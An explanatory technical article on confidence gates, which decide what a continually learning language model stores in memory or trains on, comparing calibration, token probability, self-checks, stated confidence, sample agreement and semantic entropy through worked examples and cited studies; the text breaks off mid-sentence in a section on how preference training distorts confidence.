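# Using a language model's confidence to decide what it should learn

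## What a confidence gate is

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Developers have normally trained a model once, frozen the weights and deployed the result. Many systems now keep learning after deployment. Some keep notes from one session to the next, and a few retrain on what their users do. Such a system encounters many claims from users, documents and its own reasoning. Some of those claims are false, so the system needs a rule for deciding which to keep.

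A confidence gate is one such rule. The system stores a claim, or trains on it, only if a confidence score reaches a threshold. The score comes from the model itself, which makes this about the cheapest test available, since nobody has to look anything up. A claim waiting for the decision is a candidate belief, whether the model produced it or read it somewhere, and committing the claim is a write. ("Belief" means no more here than a claim the system may later act on.)

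### One date on its way into memory

Suppose a user, Alice, asks an assistant for help with a job application and mentions that she graduated in 2012 and started her first job three years later. The assistant mixes up the two facts and writes in its notes that Alice graduated in 2015. This mistaken date is an example from *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), which proposes a gate simple enough to work through by hand.

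The software gives the model the candidate and the passage it came from, and asks it to rate how strongly the passage supports the candidate. A rating of 1 means full support, 0 means contradiction, and 0.5 means the passage is ambiguous. Ratings can vary between samples, so the software repeats the request five times and averages the ratings. It saves the candidate to memory if the average is at least 0.7 and discards it otherwise.

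The same procedure can reject or store the false 2015 date, depending on how the model rates its own mistake. If the five ratings are 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.3 and the system leaves the date out. If the model repeats its extraction mistake when it checks the date, the ratings might be 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is then 0.8, and the system stores the false claim that Alice graduated in 2015.

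The gate can also fail by discarding a true date that scored 0.6. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats the write decision as a trade-off between these two failures, because a system that writes too freely accumulates errors and one that writes too cautiously loses experience it would have needed later.

Zhang and Li's score measures how well a source supports a candidate, which is not quite the same as whether the candidate is true. If Alice misremembers her own graduation year, a note that faithfully repeats her error deserves a high score. When a candidate comes from the model's general knowledge, there may be no passage to check it against, so the score has to estimate directly whether the candidate is true, which is harder.

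Many systems have no gate. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (Owolabi, Gupta and Wang, 2026) describes a deployed pipeline at Meta that builds a memory about a user from the user's existing content. Each extracted assertion has a confidence score, but by default the pipeline saves them all to memory. In a test on 100 synthetic personas, it produced 4,715 assertions, and a second language model acting as judge found that about 8% lacked adequate support in the source. Owolabi, Gupta and Wang call a single confidence threshold the natural first step towards being more selective.

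Other systems filter by criteria other than correctness, such as novelty, recency or likely usefulness. Zhang and Li object that these criteria cannot catch the error in the example, because the value 2015 is as new, as recent and as relevant to Alice's application as the value 2012.

At least one widely available product, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, uses usefulness as the criterion for what to remember. Its documentation describes a memory, on by default in local sessions, in which the model saves notes that would be useful in a future conversation. The notes cover the user's preferences and corrections, places to find outside information, and the state of a project, including deadlines and decisions that the code doesn't reveal. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, load at the start of every later conversation, and the model opens more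 detailed files when it needs them. This criterion doesn't filter out errors, since a deadline that is off by a week looks as useful as the right one. Notes stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them, but Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period, so a note can remain after the transcript that would show it to be wrong is gone.

### Memory and weights

A write can go to an external memory or to the model's weights. An external memory, such as Claude Code's notes, keeps separate entries outside the model, and software reads them back into the model's input.

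One deployed product already updates its model's weights continually. *Real-time RL for Composer* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, distils them into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, and can produce a new version every five hours. This trains the model on feedback about its behaviour, spread over an enormous number of interactions. A model can also be trained on individual claims. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) includes prompts that have a model read a passage and list what follows from it, "directly or indirectly", and the list then becomes training text. Any item that doesn't follow from the passage is a false candidate belief that the model would be trained on.

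A gate on such a write can also use measured performance instead of confidence. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights diagnoses its own failures and edits the weights behind them, with no conventional training. One version of the procedure includes a check on reserved practice problems before the model submits an edit. If the edit is withdrawn, the model in use stays unchanged. This check requires a set of suitable problems, which is available for mathematics but mostly not for facts such as the year Alice graduated.

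The two destinations differ most in how easily a mistake can be corrected. Somebody who finds a wrong date in a notes file can correct that line without changing the rest. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that once an experience has spread across the weights, its scope is hard to localise, and tracing its origin or deleting it becomes much harder. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that an edit to the weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote or how to restore it. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, asks where in the weights a user's birthday would be, and gives this opacity as one reason most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect.

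Storing knowledge in the weights has the advantages that the model can use it without a search step and that what it learns from one case may carry over to others. But errors may carry over too, which presumably makes a false belief more harmful. A confidence threshold that is tolerable for a notes file could easily be too loose for training data.

### Why a false write costs more than a wrong answer

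If the assistant only tells Alice that she graduated in 2015, she corrects the mistake, but if it stores the date, the mistake carries into later work. The next month, the assistant uses the date to calculate her years of experience, then picks vacancies that match the total, and neither step looks like an error. Owolabi and colleagues describe the same problem with weakly supported assertions in general, which later steps reuse as established fact, relying on the stored confidence without going back to the source.

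Some false beliefs even keep an agent from finding the evidence against them. In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that a certain call to an outside service always fails, so it stops making the call and never finds out that the call works.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured how long one such error lasts. They planted a single false statement at turn 3 of 15-turn conversations with two small models (7 billion weights each). The error could survive because the system had stored it or because the user's next question had built on it, and they examined these two routes separately. Errors that entered through memory generally had longer-lasting effects. In a repair test with one of the models, cleaning up only the dialogue removed 27.5% of the remaining error, while cleaning up only the memory removed 70.2%. Even after the error had faded from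 ordinary replies, a direct question about the fact could still bring it out. Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the planted error had reached the memory, about 120 for each model, so their figures measure the effects of a false write but not how often one happens.

Finding the bad entry afterwards is also hard. In *MemDoctor* (2026), 80% of planted distortions were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. When the model diagnosed the problem without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the distortion cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the stored record appeared to support the answer. The test was small (20 scenes, one model), but it is easy to believe that a model would treat a plausible false record as evidence.

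A memory in which 95% of entries are true is less safe than it sounds, because a task may depend on several entries at once. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that if a task depends on $n$ stored facts and each is right with probability $p$, all of them are right with probability of roughly $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$ and ten facts, that is about 60%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and if they cluster, the true probability is somewhat higher.

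### Calibration and ranking ability

How many false writes get through depends on the score, and a score can be good in two quite different ways.

The first is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A score is calibrated if 80% of the claims held at 80% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. If a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 95 are right, the score is calibrated at that level. If only 80 are right, the model is overconfident by 15 points. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that calibration is a property of a group of claims. Even with perfect calibration at 95%, we can't tell from the score which five of the 100 answers are wrong.

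The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort all $N$ claims into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of claims in bin $m$. For the 100 overconfident answers above, which all fall in one bin, ECE is 0.15. Now add 100 more answers that the model holds at 60%, of which 60 are right. ECE drops to 0.075, although the first hundred answers are exactly as bad as before. A gate with its threshold at 0.9 would admit precisely those first hundred, and a fifth of them are false. So a respectable ECE is weak reassurance for a gate, which uses only the top of the scale. (ECE also shifts with the choice of bins, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der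 Wense note that researchers rarely justify.)

The second virtue is ranking ability, which is how well the score places true claims above false ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

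Either virtue can be present without the other. Imagine 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false, and two ways of scoring them:

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each true claim | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Confidence in each false claim | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| ECE, with ten equal bins | 0.186 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Threshold at 0.95 | admits all 100 claims | admits nothing |
| Threshold at 0.98 | admits the 80 true claims only | admits nothing |
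| Threshold at 0.75 | admits all 100 claims | admits all 100 claims |

Score A is badly wrong as a probability, since it gives 97% to claims that are all false. But it ranks every true claim above every false one, so a threshold of 0.98 separates them perfectly. Score B is perfectly calibrated but useless as a gate, because it gives every claim the same score, and any threshold admits either all of them or none.

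Calibration matters as well as ranking. The right threshold for score A is 0.98, but finding it requires claims already known to be true or false. A threshold of 0.95, though it sounds strict, admits all 20 false claims. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, yet it can push more claims over a fixed threshold. If a score is calibrated, at least 95% of the claims scoring 0.95 or above are true.

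An operator who wants to know how far to trust a model's confidence scores will often have to test them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

Real scores fall somewhere between A and B. They rank true claims above false ones some of the time, and how far off their values are varies with the model and the subject. Any threshold low enough to be useful will therefore admit some false claims. The gate can't catch these confident errors because it checks only the score. A higher threshold may keep out more of them, but also more true claims. Researchers have mostly measured confidence on question answering, where a wrong answer does no further harm, and much less often in systems that learn from the claims they admit. Can this score be used to decide what a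 model should learn, and how many false beliefs would the model acquire as a result?

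## The confidence signals a gate can read

A gate can get a confidence score by reading the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, asking the model how sure it is, or sampling the answer again and checking whether it changes. These methods often give conflicting scores for the same claim.

For example, a small model might answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with "The capital is Sydney". This candidate belief is false, since the capital is Canberra, but the gate has to score it without access to the correct answer. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

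### The probability of the answer

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. Suppose it answers "The capital is Sydney", with probabilities of 0.60 for "The", 0.90 for "capital", 0.95 for "is" and 0.70 for "Sydney". Suppose also that "Canberra" had a probability of 0.25 in the last position.

The simplest score is the probability of the answer token, 0.70. A close relative is the margin, which compares the chosen answer with its nearest rival:

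$$m = \log p(\text{Sydney}) - \log p(\text{Canberra}) = \log\frac{0.70}{0.25} \approx 1.03$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Both scores come from the same model run as the answer. But the software needs access to token probabilities, which many providers don't offer, and it has to know which token is the answer. That is easy in a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a letter, but harder in a notes file, where a sentence may contain a name, a date and a place, any of which could be wrong.

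The signal has some value for telling right answers from wrong ones on multiple-choice tests. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models that answered without a reasoning mode and measured AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, depending on the model and the benchmark.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested harder questions on a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Qwen2.5-7B answered each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, 64 times. On 69 questions held back for this check, samples that disagreed with the model's most common answer still had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one.

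Across the whole benchmark, the margin was slightly better at separating correct from incorrect samples than it was within a single question. It exceeded 10 nats in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. When Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −5.0 to +2.1), so the margin did not separate them. The suggested explanation is that the written reasoning has already determined the answer, and the final token only repeats it. This is an inference, because the experiment measured only the final token.

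A gate mostly needs the comparison across questions, because it applies one threshold to claims about different things. But the difference here is too small to be much use. About 66.5% of the samples were wrong to begin with, and among those with a margin above 10 nats, 64.8% were still wrong. The comparison within a question matters when two versions of one fact compete for the same place in memory, such as 2012 and 2015 for Alice's graduation. There the margin gave no detectable help at all. (These results come from one model and one unusually hard benchmark, and an attempt to repeat them on a second model produced nothing that could be evaluated.)

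A confidence score that works across questions can still fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a thought experiment. A model gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones, and its confidence is 0.95 in every answer to an easy question and 0.05 in every answer to a hard one. This score is perfectly calibrated, but it measures only how hard the question is, so it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

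### Averages over a whole response

Most claims take more than one token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which for "The capital is Sydney" is about 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so it is common to take the geometric mean instead:

$$\bar p = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, q)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, and $x_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. The example scores 0.77. This score also needs no extra computation, and the software no longer has to find the answer token.

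Two variants average something else over the response. One is entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens $v$:

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v} p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

Low entropy means high confidence. The other variant, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, use to decide when a small model should sample more answers, is the average gap between the two most probable tokens:

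$$\bar m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}\right)$$

All these averages have the same weakness because most tokens have nothing to do with the claim. Suppose the model surrounds its four-token answer with 96 tokens of fluent explanation, each at probability 0.95. The geometric mean is now 0.94. If the probability of "Sydney", the only word that matters, fell from 0.70 to 0.07, the mean would fall only to 0.92.

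Bahuguna found this dilution in responses averaging 602 tokens. In a subsample, mean entropy was 0.2232 nats over the whole response, 0.2237 over everything except the answer, and 0.0536 at the answer token. The average therefore almost entirely reflected the surrounding prose, and a threshold on it would select fluent writing. A gate that uses token probabilities should at least use those of the words that make up the claim.

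Whether token log-probabilities are summed or averaged also affects the confidence signal. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that dividing by length assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes true. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, scores every option of a multiple-choice question by its log-probability, either summed or averaged over tokens, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The sum was usually the better confidence signal, although averaging is the common choice.

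A whole-response score can also succeed for a reason that has little to do with the claim. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that response length alone ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, presumably because models write more when a problem is hard, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. For one model, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807, but the count was a proxy for length. After correction for length, its AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

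### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Instead of reading the probabilities behind the answer, software can put a second question to the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced the standard form. The prompt repeats the question, gives "Sydney" as the proposed answer, and asks whether it is true or false. The score, called P(True), is the probability of "True" as the next token. In Phalod's version the software adds up the probabilities of different spellings of each word and normalises:

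$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F}$$

If the spellings of "True" have a total probability $p_T$ of 0.62 and those of "False" a total $p_F$ of 0.31, the score is 0.67. Taubenfeld and colleagues estimate that the model has to read only about 20 extra tokens and generate one, since it doesn't need to process the question and answer again.

Models have trouble checking their own answers because they tend to rate them as plausible. In tests by Kadavath and colleagues on models of up to 52 billion weights, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by a smaller model. The P(True) scores became more reliable when the prompt included examples labelled true or false, and on short questions they improved further when the model was first shown five of its own sampled answers. The labels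 have to be collected, though, and the extra samples take more compute.

Phalod tested whether the extra question is worth asking when the token probabilities are already available. The test used five small models and two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception). The table gives AUROC for the two likelihood scores and the self-check.

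| Model | ARC, averaged | ARC, summed | ARC, self-check | TruthfulQA, averaged | TruthfulQA, summed | TruthfulQA, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
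| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check was clearly the best ranking signal for three of the five models. With Qwen-7B and an error limit of 10%, a system could keep 46% of the answers using the self-check, 33% using the summed likelihood and 1% using the average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, the self-check never beat both likelihood scores, and for TinyLlama it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Changing the prompt to describe the task as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's score on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

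A model may be able to catch a slip in its own reasoning but not a misconception it picked up in training, because it would rely on the same misconception to check the answer. "Sydney" is an error of the second kind. Phalod calls this an interpretation, since the benchmarks differ in other ways too, but it should still worry anyone who plans to have a model check its own beliefs. Self-evaluation improved with size in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, so large current models may well do better than these five, but the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B result shows that size alone doesn't guarantee it.

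### Stated confidence

The gate in the graduation-date example used a confidence rating that the model wrote as a number. For the Australian question, the software might ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and the model might answer "90". Of the signals that take little compute, only this one needs no access to token probabilities, so it works with nearly any model.

Stated confidence can be too coarse to use. Gemma 4 31B, one of Kumaran's models, gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the items in one benchmark. Sometimes there is no number to use. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions in one comparison.

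A more basic problem is that stated confidence may not measure how likely an answer is to be correct. In Kumaran's experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing what came next. It was later shown its answer and had to choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". If stated confidence were an estimate of correctness, it should predict that choice only about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right.

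Models' numerical confidence ratings predicted whether they would stand by an answer much better than whether the answer was correct. The ratings' AUROC was 0.51 to 0.68 for correctness and typically 0.20 higher for the decision. Token probabilities at the answer showed no such reliable gap. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the token probabilities, the remainder barely predicted correctness but still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer. Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than correctness in four reasoning models. In Gemma 4, shifting the internal activity linked to stated confidence changed the later decisions, which suggests that the rating and the decision draw on a shared internal state.

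Stated confidence appears to measure mainly how readily the model commits to a claim. This is awkward for a gate, because the false beliefs that a model readily commits to do the most harm in memory.

Stated confidence was also weak at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared pairs of such answers, one right and one wrong, from nine models on four benchmarks. Confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 100 was higher for the right answer in 56.1% of pairs, compared with 59.0% for the geometric mean of token probabilities and 62.3% for P(True). Chance would give 50%, so none of these is a good way to choose between two conflicting versions of a fact.

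### Agreement across samples

Models usually sample their tokens at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Agreement uses this variation. If $n_a$ of $K$ samples give answer $a$, then

$$A(a) = \frac{n_a}{K}$$

Suppose seven of ten samples contain the answer Sydney in some wording, two contain Canberra and one contains Melbourne. The candidate, Sydney, then has an agreement of 0.7. The score can be computed from text alone, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, which is a lot for a model that reasons at length. The scale also depends on the question format. With four options, the most common answer always has an agreement of at least 0.25.

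When a model can't solve a problem, its sampled answers sometimes scatter, and low agreement can then flag the error. Yang and colleagues studied two very small models, of at most a billion weights, on mathematics problems. Taking a vote over five samples turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3 to 10.5% of problems, and in 80 to 90% of these cases the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. A gate that required an agreement of at least 0.6, or three of the five votes, would have blocked most of those errors.

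Cases where a model repeats the same wrong answer are harder. Bahuguna sorted the 198 science questions by the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Where that share was at least 75%, the answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% of the time for Llama-3-8B. Llama's most common answers were slightly more accurate, at 30.4%, where agreement was lowest. In a much larger audit, with 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models, Ding found a positive but weak relation between agreement and correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The largest model's answers were the most consistent but no more accurate than the middle model's. Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from a preference for certain option positions.

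Multiple-choice tests do exaggerate the problem, because no signal can tell a lucky guess from knowledge. Althoubi works out the effect. If a model with accuracy $a$ guesses evenly among the options whenever it doesn't know, and a guess succeeds with probability $c$, the fraction of questions to which it knows the answer is

$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Llama's accuracy on single samples was 27.3% and $c$ is 0.25, so $k$ is about 3%. Nearly nine in ten of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, so we can learn little about agreement from its odd result. Qwen's 52.5% is more informative because its accuracy was 34.2%, which leaves some real knowledge to detect. The same signal looks far better on open-ended mathematics, where Althoubi measured an AUROC above 0.9 for agreement over eight samples. Agreement seems to be a good signal where models are mostly right and wrong answers can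 take many forms, but a poor one on hard questions with a few tempting options.

### How reasoning changes agreement and token probability

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes them more accurate but also changes how they fail. Althoubi collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. The core of the study compares Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference must come from the reasoning. Testing two model sizes on five benchmarks gave ten comparisons.

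The study measures how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the probability that two of them, drawn at random, are the same is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

Six wrong answers of which four say Sydney and two say Melbourne give 14/30, or 0.47. Six that all say Sydney give 1.

Turning on reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. With the larger model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49, and the number of distinct answers fell from 542 to 334. Because a reasoning model gets fewer problems wrong, the two conditions cover different problems. Althoubi therefore also compared them on only the problems that both got wrong at least twice, and the effect appeared in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

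But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A gate on a reasoning model would therefore receive fewer false candidates, but each would be more likely to have high agreement. On balance, reasoning made the ranking slightly worse. With the 8-billion-weight model, the AUROC of agreement on MATH-500 was 0.952 without reasoning and 0.918 with it. Althoubi proposes that this concentration of wrong answers is why agreement failed on the 198 science questions. It can be only part of the reason, because neither model tested on those questions was a reasoning model.

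Switching on reasoning also changed how token probability related to correctness. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including the log-probability of the answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, a more probable answer token was therefore more likely to be wrong, given the other five signals. This fits the idea that the token's probability reflects how strongly the chain of reasoning favours an answer. The reversal occurred only at that size, as the weight for the 32-billion-parameter model was negative in both modes. Even so, an operator who switches on a reasoning mode can't assume that an existing threshold on token probability will work as it did before.

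### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for letters and numbers, but people and models can phrase a claim in many ways. If the seven samples that name Sydney consist of four that say "Sydney" and three that say "It's Sydney", a literal count finds four different answers and makes the model look less certain than it is. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, groups the samples by meaning first and then measures how widely they spread over the groups:

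$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c)$$

In the full version, $P(c)$ is the total probability of the sampled answers in group $c$, normalised so that the groups add up to one. A simpler version, for when a model's probabilities aren't available, uses the share of samples in each group. For the ten samples, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats, compared with 1.28 for the literal wordings. The semantic entropy is zero when all samples have the same meaning.

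A second model forms the groups by checking whether two answers imply each other, given the question. Ten samples make 45 pairs, but each new answer only needs to be compared with one member of each existing group. A small model can make these comparisons, and sampling the answers takes most of the compute.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared semantic entropy with other methods on 30 combinations of models and question sets. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. The models (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral) are now old, but the advantage held from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

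The method can also score statements, and most candidates for memory are statements. In a test on GPT-4's biographies of little-known people, Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers and measured how well these matched one another and the original claim. A gate could do the same with a sentence from a document, though this would take several more calls to the model.

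Grouping errors can make a model look uncertain when its answers are compatible. In one example, some samples gave the date of a product launch as 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998, and the software put them in separate groups. Whether the difference between a full date and a year matters depends on what the memory is for.

The more serious limitation is that entropy measures how much the samples vary, regardless of which answer they agree on. Semantic entropy is zero whether ten samples all say Sydney or all say Canberra. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method targets arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Entropy is also a single value for the whole question. If the samples split seven, two and one, the candidate "Melbourne" would receive the same 0.80 as "Sydney", so a gate should also check that the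 candidate belongs to the largest group.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, used four models with 3 to 8 billion weights to examine what this does to a system that must keep its errors under a fixed limit. With Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, many answers, some right and some wrong, had an entropy of almost exactly zero, so no threshold could separate them. On biomedical questions with Ministral 8B, the entropy-based scores couldn't get the error rate below 15% unless the system declined to answer almost everything. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the remaining errors are already at the most confident end of the scale.

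A score that came from outside the sampled answers did help. Phillips and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The probe gave different scores to many of the answers that all had an entropy of zero, and combining the two signals improved most results. But training the probe requires questions with known answers. On the hardest question set, where the models were often wrong, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help keep errors to a target rate.

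### What each signal measures

The false claim about Sydney now has a full set of scores:

| Signal | Score for "Sydney" | Extra cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.70 | none | how strongly the preceding text leads to this word |
| Average token probability | 0.77 | none | how predictable the whole wording is |
| P(True) | 0.67 | one short question | whether the model endorses the claim when it reads it back |
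| Stated confidence | 0.90 | one short question | how ready the model is to stand by the claim |
| Agreement | 0.70 | nine more samples | how reliably the model repeats the claim |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 nats | nine more samples and a comparison of meanings | how many different answers the model gives |

With a threshold of 0.75, a gate would store the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia if it used the average token probability or the stated confidence, and discard it if it used the answer token's probability, P(True) or agreement. (Higher semantic entropy means lower confidence, so it needs its own threshold.) The claim, the model and its knowledge are the same in every row. Each score describes the model's behaviour towards the claim, which is evidence of truth only as far as the model's knowledge of the subject is sound.

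Combining confidence signals has added little to using agreement alone. When Ding compared three signals on 50 GPQA questions, the correlations with correctness were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), with wide uncertainty around each. Averaging the three rankings gave 0.30. Althoubi's six-signal formula improved slightly on agreement alone when the results included the benchmark used to fit it. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was zero to three decimal places.

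## How post-training distorts confidence and what repairs it

How reliable a model's confidence is as a signal for a gate depends on how the model was trained. Pre-training produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable.

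Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training made the match worse. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues suggested asking such models to state their confidence in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They studied models after preference training, which rewards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. These models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

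OpenAI's comparison was unusual, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that later releases did not repeat it. Most of the newer evidence comes from researchers who test small open models on questions with known answers. None of the experiments below used a gate in a system that learns.

### How a reward changes probabilities

Reinforcement learning from preferences has two parts: a reward $r(x,y)$ for answering question $x$ with $y$, and a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before this stage of training. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

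$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

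where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the old one, with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled.

Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and that these figures are calibrated. Raters like the first answer better, perhaps because it reads more smoothly, so its reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the new odds are

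$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{first})}{\pi^*(\text{second})} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\times e^{1/0.5} \approx 11.1$$

which puts the first answer at about 92%. It is no likelier to be true than before, so the model is now overconfident by 32 points, and a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would admit an answer that it used to reject. With $\beta = 0.25$ the figure would be 99%. If the raters had preferred the second answer by the same margin, its probability would have risen from 40% to 83%.

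The formula describes an end point that real training may not reach. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use the same form for a single small update, which approximately multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{\eta\Delta r}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that repeated small updates in the same direction can turn even a slight advantage in reward into near certainty.

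Some of the added confidence may be justified. If training rewards correct answers, accuracy rises too, and calibration depends on whether confidence or accuracy rises more.

### Preference collapse

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. Preference collapse occurs when training gives the preferred answer a larger share of the probability than the share of people who prefer it. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, write this as

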